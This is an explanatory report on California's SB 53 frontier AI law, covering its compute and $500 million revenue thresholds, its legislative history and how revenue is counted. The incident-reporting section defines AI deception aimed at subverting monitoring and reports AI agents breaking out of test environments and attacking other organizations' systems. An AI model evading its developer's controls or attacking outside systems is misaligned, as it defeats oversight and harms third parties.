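# California's SB 53 and the $500 million revenue test for frontier AI developers

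## What does SB 53 require, and of which developers?

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California statute on the safety of the most powerful AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Its effective date was January 1, 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). It was the first state statute specifically on the safety of "frontier" AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

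The Act works mainly through disclosure. Companies that build the largest models must publish certain information about them, report serious accidents to the state and let safety staff raise concerns freely. A company's obligations depend on the amount of computing used to train its model and, if that amount passes the Act's threshold, on the yearly revenue of its corporate group.

### Compute and foundation models

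The AI models that SB 53 covers are very large sets of numbers called weights. A developer trains a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. This process consists of simple arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, and each arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. SB 53's first threshold is 10^26 FLOPs, a one followed by 26 zeros.

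The statute's threshold of 10^26 is a total number of operations, however long they take. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, at one point defines FLOP as operations "per second", which would measure a machine's speed. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, while ten thousand such chips, running without pause or loss, would take about 116 days.

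The computing threshold applies only to foundation models, which the Act defines as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The committee's analysis contrasts Netflix's system for suggesting films, which is trained on its users' viewing habits, with ChatGPT, which draws on text from the internet and can write about almost anything. A film recommender falls outside the Act no matter how much computing power was used to train it.

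Legislators based the threshold on training compute because it has tracked how capable models are. The committee explained that progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", meaning that developers put more resources into training, so the most advanced models at any moment tend to be those trained with the most compute. The committee also acknowledged that this proxy may become less reliable, since more efficient training could lower the compute needed for a model capable of catastrophic harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's 10^26. This report, known as the Working Group report, came from the expert group that Newsom convened after he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill.

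### Three definitions, one inside another

The definitions are in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, and the Department of Technology must review them every year. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the result is a frontier model.

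The counting rule is less clear for a company that builds on another company's model. It refers to modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" without specifying who must have trained that model. On a broad reading, a firm that lightly fine-tunes another firm's very large model would have to count all the compute used to train it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised a related problem in a letter that the committee reproduced, asking for a clause to free the original developer from responsibility for models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The enacted text contains no such clause, and it does not settle whether a fine-tuner must count the original model's compute.

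A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A developer that has begun a training run and intends to take it past 10^26 operations already qualifies, but a company that only plans to start such a run next year does not. The committee's paraphrase, "plans to train", is looser than the statute.

The narrowest category is the large frontier developer, which is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are the persons that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controller with it, so the test covers the whole group's revenue. The Act has no name for a frontier developer with revenues at or below $500 million, so this report uses the term "smaller frontier developer."

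Revenue alone never brings a company under the Act, because a large frontier developer must first be a frontier developer. A bank with $50 billion in revenue that trains no frontier model has no obligations under the Act. A laboratory with $40 million in revenue and one model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a smaller frontier developer. It would be a large frontier developer if a group with $600 million in revenue had owned it throughout the previous year. When the law was new, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that most of its requirements depend on both the revenue and compute thresholds, and that outside analysts estimated only a few models exceeded the compute threshold.

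SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, regardless of the developer's revenue.

### What each tier owes

Nearly all the duties in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a significant part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition requires both this scale of harm and one of these kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as alternatives,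 which makes the definition look much broader than it is. The definition also excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

The table compares the two tiers. A large frontier developer must meet all the requirements in both the middle and right-hand columns.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
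|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework; review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Website, means of contact, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, other steps taken under the framework |
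| Critical safety incidents | Report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Models in internal use | No duty | Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make none about following the framework |
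| Whistleblowers | No gagging of or retaliation against covered employees; clear notice of their rights | Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The most demanding requirement is the framework, in which a large frontier developer describes how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies to such a model, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it responds to incidents. The framework must also cover the risks of models used only in-house, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The Legislature set no standard for these practices. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained, developers must disclose whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but they decide the content.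 The framework has legal force because developers must comply with what they publish, so if a company promises little, its framework creates few legal obligations.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the reasoning behind this arrangement. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and equips public bodies to check their claims. On November 18, 2026, Newsom recommended that the state go further by setting baseline standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislative expert Chris Micheli expected lawmakers to take up AI regulation no earlier than January 2027, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative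 session* (2026).

There is far less to verify for a smaller frontier developer. Its transparency report need not include any information about danger. A web address, a contact form, a release date, a list of languages and output types, and a description of permitted and intended uses would satisfy SB 53. The Act requires summaries of risk assessments only from large frontier developers, in a separate paragraph, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists them among the things every frontier developer must publish. The Act does not require a smaller developer to assess catastrophic risk.

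The gap between large and smaller frontier developers widens when a developer trains a model but does not deploy it. A developer must issue a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party for use, modification or copying. Giving it to an outside body mainly for evaluation does not count. According to the September 2025 analysis, legislators wanted a second source of information because the most serious risks may appear well before release, and transparency reports cover only released models. The quarterly summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, address that concern for large frontier developers. A smaller developer that releases nothing files neither document, and the state might learn of its model only through an incident report or a whistleblower.

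Incident reporting is the one substantial duty that falls on both tiers in identical terms. Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
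- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these categories can occur without actual harm. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) called this a high bar, after a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments and attacked other organizations' systems. Newsom's order of September 2026 asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like these, which suggests he did not think the existing categories reliably covered them. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reported that California has also sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform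 Hugging Face, but did not name the statute behind the suit.

The whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code, apply to every frontier developer but cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The committee noted that the September 2025 amendments removed contractors, which excludes the outside testers and auditors whom companies hire to probe their models. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized these late changes for narrowing eligibility. Other employees keep California's general protection for workers who report violations of law. Covered employees may report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from any of the company's foundation models, including those below 10^26 operations. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority,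 or a colleague with the power to investigate.

A large frontier developer must also give these employees an anonymous channel for reporting inside the company. It must send anyone who uses the channel a monthly update on the investigation. It must also share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director accused in a disclosure.

### Who can be fined

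SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents and bars them all from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but only large frontier developers face its civil penalty for violations. Section 22757.15 sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation, scaled to severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover it. The committee's analysis before the final vote described the penalty the same way, and the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* has the same wording.

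A smaller frontier developer breaks the law if it releases a frontier model without a transparency report or conceals a critical safety incident, but SB 53 gives the Attorney General no penalty to seek against it. The Legislature stated that SB 53 does not affect remedies under other laws, so a prosecutor might try suing under a more general statute, such as California's unfair competition law. SB 53 does not provide for such a suit or rule it out.

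A covered employee can, however, sue any frontier developer for retaliation, whatever its revenue. The employee can ask the court for an injunction and recover attorney's fees if the claim succeeds. Once the employee has shown that protected activity contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. Reporting a violation of the Act is protected, so an engineer fired for pointing out a missing transparency report could sue a smaller developer, even though the state could not fine that developer under SB 53 for the missing report.

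## Why did the bill move from training cost to revenue?

SB 53 gained its $500 million revenue test on September 5, 2025, twenty-four days before Newsom signed the bill. By then Wiener had spent more than a year looking for a definition that would cover the richest AI developers but exempt startups. SB 1047 had set minimums for both the cost of training a model and the number of operations used to train it. An early version of SB 53 kept only the cost minimum, and a later version used only the operations minimum. A committee then added a condition on the developer's revenue.

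| Version | Compute condition | Money condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, or comparable capability | None |
| SB 1047, June 2024 | More than 10^26 operations | Training compute worth over $100 million at market cloud prices |
| SB 53, text of March 5, 2025 | None | Training compute worth at least $100 million at market cloud prices |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | None |
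| SB 53, July 17, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Developer's revenue over $100 million in the preceding calendar year |
| SB 53, September 5, 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | For the heavier duties only: group revenue over $500 million in the preceding calendar year |

Wiener gave much the same reason for the financial threshold in 2024 and 2025, which was to exempt small companies from the main duties. The reasons for measuring a company's size by its revenue instead of its model's training cost are partly on the record and partly inferred.

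### SB 1047 and the price of a training run

Wiener announced a minimum training cost for models covered by SB 1047 at a town hall in 2024, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on the event. Until then, 10^26 operations had been enough to bring a model under the bill. The change added a requirement that training cost at least $100 million. "We're not looking to cover startups," he told the audience, and he said he wanted the bill to be "light touch". He faced opposition from the trade association TechNet, the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, and partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill, said the definition was aimed at "a very narrow group of developers" that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

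The amended text turned this into a formula, which appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The cost of the computing had to exceed $100 million at the average market price of cloud compute when training began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Cloud compute is computing power that customers rent from the owner of a data center, usually by the hour. A developer that trained on its own chips therefore had to work out what renting the same amount of computing would have cost, regardless of what it had actually spent.

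The $100 million cost floor also limited the regulator's power. From 2027 a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, could have changed the number of operations in the definition, but the committee stressed that only the Legislature could change the $100 million. A model trained from scratch with less than $100 million of computing would have stayed outside the definition however far the division lowered the number of operations. The June text had no separate cost condition for models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model.

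At 2024 prices, the $100 million cost threshold was probably stricter than the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler estimated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. At that rate, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at $84 million, would have passed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold. If the price of computing had halved, the gap would have widened, because a developer could have used almost 2.9 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million. The amendment also provided for yearly inflation adjustments from 2026, which would have raised the cost threshold while the price of computing was likely to fall.

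Supporters expected the bill to cover hardly anyone at first. In June 2024 the committee described the bill's subject as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", so as the committee understood it, the bill did not yet cover any models.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. Wiener had sharpened the bill's focus to reassure critics, but Newsom objected to that focus in his veto message. He wrote that by "focusing only on the most expensive and large-scale models", the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced his message a year later.

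Newsom's veto affected the definition mainly indirectly, through the Working Group he convened afterwards. His objection doesn't explain the change to revenue, because it applies to a revenue test as well. He was worried about dangerous models that were too small or too cheap for the bill to cover. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, so those models remain outside it, and the revenue condition also reduces the obligations of some developers of larger models.

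### The first versions of SB 53

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. The policy database AGORA lists the March 5 text as *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). That version provided for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and protected employees who reported dangerous AI. It did not require a safety framework or a transparency report.

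This version had a training-cost test and no compute threshold. A "developer" was a person that had trained at least one foundation model with computing power worth at least $100 million at "prevailing market prices of cloud compute". The wording was looser than SB 1047's because it did not say which date's prices applied or who should assess the cost. The test would have been awkward in a whistleblower law, because an engineer checking whether the law protected her would have needed to know what her employer's training run would have cost at market prices, and few people outside management would have had the figures to work it out.

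The bill still dealt with CalCompute and whistleblowers when the Senate Judiciary Committee heard the March 27 version on April 8. Senators amended it again on May 23 and passed it 37–0 on May 28, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The Working Group published its report in June. By July 8, Wiener had added the transparency duties and replaced the cost definition with a compute threshold.

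Under the July 8 text, a "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, by the government relations firm MultiState, pointed out that the bill had no dollar threshold, whereas New York's pending RAISE Act required $100 million of training spending. A startup with no income would have had to meet every requirement in the bill once it began a large enough training run.

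Wiener nevertheless meant the bill for rich companies, and the number of operations served as a proxy for their financial resources. In a statement in the committee's July analysis, he described the covered developers as "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. According to one of the bill's legislative findings, a threshold of 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers". This version would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" from 2027, but only to cover "well-resourced" developers at the frontier.

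It was a rough substitute, even by supporters' own figures. Some of them said publicly that summer that a run of 10^26 operations cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. That is well short of "hundreds of millions", and a company could raise it from investors before selling anything.

### The committee adds a revenue condition

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill on July 16, and Wiener agreed to its amendments. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations dates the amended text to July 17. The amended definition of a large developer also required annual gross revenues of more than $100 million in the preceding calendar year. Because the definition now included revenue, the bill no longer had to rely on the finding that the compute threshold captured only highly resourced developers, and the amendments removed it.

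The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said it wanted "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups" and that the change from training cost to revenue would confine the requirements to major developers. It also presented the revenue condition as a response to the Working Group's doubts about compute as a measure.

The Working Group had concluded that a compute threshold, if legislators used one at all, might work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen for entities" deserving closer scrutiny. A developer can count the operations used to train a model more easily than it can establish what the model is able to do. A high count does not show that a model is dangerous, so someone still has to look more closely.

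In the same passage, the experts thought compute might still be the best measure of what goes into a model, because dataset size and monetary cost are difficult to calibrate across developers. Two companies can run identical training and record very different costs. One may own its data center and pay mainly for electricity and the wear on its chips, while the other rents at a discount from a cloud company that is also its investor. SB 1047 had tried to remove such differences by applying one market price to all developers, which made them comparable but relied on a price that many of them never paid.

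The committee quoted this passage immediately before it announced the revenue condition. The passage probably helps explain why nobody brought back the minimum training cost from SB 1047, which Wiener had used for the same purpose a year earlier. But the committee never compared cost with revenue, so this is an inference.

The Working Group's doubts about compute only partly support the revenue condition, because they are a reason not to rely on compute alone but don't settle what else to examine. A legislature that used compute as a first screen might have looked next at the model's capabilities or its number of users. The Working Group pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider these and several other factors, including the estimated cost of training. The committee chose the company's revenue, although the Working Group had cautioned against general company-level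 thresholds. Since a developer had to meet both conditions, adding revenue could only reduce the number of developers covered. The wish to protect startups explains the amendment much better than the doubts about compute do.

The committee explained the $100 million figure by noting that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had referred to a revenue threshold of that amount in its own transparency proposal, published on July 7, nine days before the hearing. The committee gave no calculation of what compliance would cost or what a company with that much revenue could afford. Anthropic had also suggested a spending figure as an alternative, but the amendment did not include it.

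At the time, supporters knew of two developers that met both conditions, OpenAI and xAI. Others might have crossed 10^26 operations without announcing it, because companies did not have to publish their training compute.

### Why a training cost is harder to check

There is a practical argument for revenue that neither Wiener nor the committee spelled out. Most of it appeared in the July 8 text's instructions to the Attorney General for writing a new definition. The Attorney General had to consider whether developers could tell before training or deployment that the rules would apply to them, how simple that was to determine, and whether outsiders could verify it. The Working Group had compared thresholds on similar grounds. These instructions governed future regulations and did not justify the revenue condition itself, but they indicate what the drafters valued in a definition.

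SB 1047's cost test is complicated and hard to verify. Cloud companies generally sell time on chips, not individual operations, so a developer would have had to convert operations into chip time. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 percent of that during training. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours. The run costs about $90 million at $1.30 per chip-hour, which leaves the model outside the bill, but about $111 million at $1.60, which means the model is covered.

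Both prices could be defensible. Rates differ between types of chip, between short rentals and long contracts, and between large and small customers, and the text did not specify how to average them. The cost also depends on efficiency. If the chips achieve 50 percent of their full speed, the same run needs about 56 million chip-hours, and even at $1.60 the cost falls to $89 million. To challenge the developer's estimate, an outsider would have needed the developer's training logs and a view on the rental market, while the developer only had to show that its assessment was reasonable.

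The developer would also have had two reasons to underestimate the training cost. An estimate under $100 million would have exempted the model from SB 1047. For a covered model, the bill capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so valuing a run at $110 million instead of $150 million would have cut the maximum first fine from $15 million to $11 million. SB 53 caps penalties at a fixed sum, so a lower cost estimate would not reduce them.

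Companies already calculate gross revenue for tax authorities, lenders and investors, and those listed on a stock exchange publish it in audited accounts. A revenue test also needs only one figure per company each year, whereas a cost test requires a new estimate for every large training run. Because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, a developer knows early in the year whether it exceeds the threshold.

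The advantage is smaller for private companies, which need not publish their accounts. Journalists and researchers may have only leaked or rounded figures for them, although the Attorney General could seek the accounts in a lawsuit. The revenue test also does not remove the need to verify compute. A company with enough revenue to meet the test can still dispute whether its model passed 10^26 operations, and the evidence is in its own logs. SB 53 therefore still relies on one quantity that outsiders would struggle to check, down from two in SB 1047.

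The revenue condition also avoids a problem that falling chip prices would have caused under SB 1047. A fixed sum buys more computing each year, so a training-cost threshold would exempt larger and larger models unless legislators lowered it. This would have been a good reason to drop the cost threshold, but the committee did not give it as one.

### From $100 million to $500 million

Wiener amended the bill again on the Assembly floor, and the September 5 text went back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11. The committee said the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". The changes it listed included the increase from $100 million to $500 million, the removal of mandatory independent audits, and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

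The September text raised the revenue threshold and introduced the two tiers of the enacted law. Under the July text, a developer either was a large developer with every duty or fell outside the bill. The effect of the change depended on a company's revenue. A laboratory with a frontier model and $40 million in revenue had no duties under the July text but now had those of the lower tier. One with $300 million lost most of the duties it would have had in July, and one with $2 billion stayed in the top category.

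The September text raised the revenue threshold fivefold but also counted the revenue of affiliates. The July amendment had counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model, so a research subsidiary with little income of its own might have fallen below the threshold even if its parent was one of the largest companies in the world.

Wiener defended the revenue threshold at the hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He said companies with at least $500 million in revenue were the ones "typically deploying these massive models". He did not want to put the same obligations on startups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", and he acknowledged the argument that startups lack the resources of large companies. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, objected that bad actors with less than $500 million would be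 "under the radar". Wiener replied that smaller developers would still have some obligations and that drawing any such line meant "striking a balance". The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

He did not estimate how many companies would exceed the new threshold, saying only that the expense of training kept the field to "a limited number of labs". The committee's analysis contains no estimate either.

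In his answers, Wiener explained why SB 53 treats large and small companies differently, but not why the boundary is $500 million rather than $250 million or $1 billion. The committee's analysis, the letters it reproduced and the hearing transcript all mention the figure without giving a reason for it. The July figure had a source in Anthropic's proposal, but the September figure has no such source.

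The phrase "opposition concerns" is not enough to explain the change, because the opponents who wrote to the committee asked for something else. In the letter the committee printed, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They complained that the bill left out small developers of potentially dangerous models and noted that they had taken the same position on SB 1047. Raising the threshold to $500 million moved the bill further from that request. Anthropic supported the bill and praised its exemptions for smaller companies, but did not ask for a higher threshold in the printed part of its letter.

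Adam Billen of Encode, another of the bill's sponsors, gave the committee the most specific account of where the changes came from. He testified that the final amendments came from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. According to CalMatters' transcript, he said they addressed "good faith concerns about large developers" and added transparency requirements for small ones. The $500 million figure was therefore probably part of a bargain that shrank the top tier and gave some duties to the developers below it. Billen did not say who had proposed the number.

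Another possible explanation is that AI companies' revenues can grow very quickly, so a $100 million threshold might soon have covered firms that legislators still regarded as startups. Wiener may also have wanted a threshold high enough that nobody could call the companies above it small, because critics had argued throughout 2024 that SB 1047 would harm startups. Both explanations fit his public statements, but there is no direct evidence for either.

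Winshell's reporting for the San Francisco Public Press shows that little of the September bargaining is public. Shortly after the bill passed, he asked Wiener why it had been amended late in the process, and Wiener said he could not recall the details. Winshell focused mainly on the whistleblower provisions, but he also asked who had taken part in the process, and Wiener's office declined to answer. A spokesman did acknowledge that the senator had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". When the outlet requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters to other committees but withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It cited a legal exemption that allowed it to keep them private but did not require it to.

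## How is the $500 million counted?

SB 53 sets out the revenue test in one sentence, under which a frontier developer adds its affiliates' "annual gross revenues" for the previous calendar year to its own. The statute defines "affiliate" in terms of "control", but it defines neither "control" nor "annual gross revenues". Law firms writing for clients in October 2025 did not address these gaps. DLA Piper quoted the phrase "annual gross revenues" without comment, and Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) shortened the test to "more than $500 million prior-year revenue", which leaves out the affiliates.

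A company with $450 million or $550 million in revenue could fall above or below the $500 million threshold, depending on how it interprets the law's undefined terms. The interpretation wouldn't change the result for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

### What counts as gross revenue

Gross revenue normally means what a company earns from customers before subtracting costs, so a company can pass the test while losing money. Anthropic had $4,585 million in revenue and an operating loss of $8,060 million in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash*, but only the revenue counts under SB 53.

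The definition also covers revenue from any source, anywhere. A supermarket group with $40 billion in grocery sales would be a large frontier developer if it trained one frontier model, even if it never sold any AI.

Sales through a partner are harder to count. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their own cloud customers. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A developer can record the customer's whole payment as revenue and the fee as an expense (gross booking), or record only what it receives (net booking). Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's 2025 sales, or 47 percent, went through cloud marketplaces. Reuters calculated that the platforms received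 roughly $351 million in fees, about 16 percent of those sales. Anthropic books such fees as an operating expense. OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*.

Booking revenue gross or net could decide whether a laboratory near the $500 million threshold exceeds it. Suppose customers pay $520 million for a laboratory's models, and that it sells the same share through clouds as Anthropic and pays the same fee rate. Its cloud sales would be $244 million, and the fees on them would be $39 million. Its revenue would be $520 million if it books sales gross and $481 million if it books them net of fees.

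The word "gross" in the statute does not clearly settle how to count cloud sales. It may mean only that a company cannot subtract its costs, in which case the revenue figure in its accounts stands, whether it recorded those sales before or after the cloud companies' fees. Or it may mean that a company that records sales after fees must add the fees back. The first reading is simpler, since it uses an existing figure, but it could put two developers with identical customers in different tiers because their contracts with the cloud companies differ.

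Interest probably does not count toward the $500 million, because operating companies usually report it separately from revenue. The amounts can be large. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026. At 4 percent a year, a laboratory with $12.5 billion in the bank would earn $500 million in interest. Tax laws often use the phrase "gross receipts" and define it to include interest, but SB 53 does not use that phrase. Money from investors is not revenue on any ordinary reading, so a laboratory can be very rich and still fall below the threshold.

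Sales within a group could also make the total unclear, because the Act counts what the developer and its affiliates earned "collectively". For example, a parent company might have $400 million in outside sales and an AI subsidiary that sells only to the parent, for $150 million. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $550 million. Consolidated accounts, which treat the group as one company, would exclude the internal sale and show $400 million. The consolidated figure is a more sensible measure of the group's size, but the Act does not mention consolidation.

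### Which year, and in which currency

The test uses calendar years, but many companies keep their accounts by a different year. For example, a company whose financial year ends in June might have revenue of $150 million in the second half of 2025, $230 million in the first half of 2026 and $340 million in the second half of 2026. Its latest annual accounts, for the year to June 2026, would show $380 million. But its revenue for calendar 2026 would be $570 million, so it would become a large frontier developer in January 2027. It would have to work out the calendar-year total from its monthly or quarterly books.

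A foreign developer must also convert its revenue into dollars, and the Act does not specify an exchange rate. Revenue of €450 million is $486 million at $1.08 to the euro and $518 million at $1.15. The euro can move that far within a year, so a company might be below $500 million at the year's average rate and above it at the December 31 rate.

A company with exactly $500 million in annual revenue stays in the lower tier, and one that earns more moves to the upper tier the following January 1. The section on frameworks contains no grace period, so on its face it requires a newly large developer to have a published framework that day, before the developer has closed its books for the previous year. A fast-growing company would therefore have to prepare based on its own revenue forecast.

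The Department of Technology can consider these problems in its yearly review of the definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to weigh the same practical points that the July 2025 bill set for the Attorney General, and to make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027.

### The time lag

The $500 million test in SB 53 uses the revenue a company booked over the year. AI companies usually publicize their run rate instead, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A company that took in $100 million in December has a run rate of $1.2 billion, but if it was growing, it booked much less than that over the year because its revenue was lower in earlier months.

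Suppose a laboratory's annualized revenue rises evenly from zero on January 1 to $1 billion on December 31. It averages $500 million, so the laboratory's actual revenue for the year is exactly $500 million. The laboratory therefore remains a smaller frontier developer throughout the following year, even though it starts that year with annualized revenue at twice the threshold.

Successful startups more often grow by a steady percentage, and then the gap can be wider. Let R be the run rate at the end of the year and g the factor by which it grew during the year, so that the year began at R/g. After a fraction t of the year has passed, the run rate is R × g^(t − 1). Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the revenue booked in the year:

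Booked revenue = R(1 − 1/g) / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the run rate grows tenfold, g is 10 and ln g is about 2.303, so booked revenue is about 39 percent (0.9/2.303) of the year-end run rate. The laboratory's booked revenue therefore exceeds $500 million only if its year-end run rate is above about $1.28 billion. The table also gives the results for slower growth.

| Growth in run rate over the year | Booked revenue as a share of year-end run rate | Year-end run rate at which booked revenue reaches $500 million | Run rate one year later, if growth continues |
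|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 72% | $0.69 billion | $1.39 billion |
| 3 times | 61% | $0.82 billion | $2.47 billion |
| 5 times | 50% | $1.01 billion | $5.03 billion |
| 10 times | 39% | $1.28 billion | $12.8 billion |

The last column shows how large a laboratory can become before the heavier duties apply. If a laboratory's revenue grows tenfold a year and falls just short of $500 million in the first year, the laboratory remains a smaller frontier developer throughout the second. Its second-year revenue reaches $500 million by about mid-April, but its status does not change until the following January. By then it has earned about $5 billion for the year, and its annual run rate has passed $12 billion.

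Anthropic grew at almost this pace. Its run rate rose from $87 million in January 2024 to $1 billion that December, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. From those figures, the formula estimates 2024 revenue at about $374 million, compared with the $386 million Anthropic booked.

The formula is less accurate for 2025. The run rate reached $9 billion by the end of that year, and steady ninefold growth from $1 billion would have produced about $3.6 billion in revenue, a billion less than Anthropic booked. Growth came earlier in the year than the formula assumes. The run rate was already $3 billion at the end of May, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*, and over $5 billion in August, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Valued at $183 Billion Amid ‘Exponential Growth in Demand’*. Linear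 growth from $1 billion to $9 billion would have produced $5 billion in revenue, so the actual growth path was between the two models.

If SB 53 had applied in 2025, Anthropic would have been below the $500 million threshold for the whole year, because its 2024 revenue was $386 million. It would not have had to produce a framework or summaries of its risk assessments, even though its revenue in the first six months of 2025 alone was $1,163 million. The July 2025 version of the bill, with its $100 million threshold, would have covered Anthropic, so the September amendment would have changed how the law treated one of the leading AI developers. But the Act took effect in January 2026, when the preceding year was 2025, and Anthropic was far above the threshold from the first day.

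Outsiders could easily have assumed, wrongly, that Anthropic was over the threshold, because its reported run rate at the start of 2025 was about $1 billion, twice the threshold. The company did not publish full accounts until October 2026.

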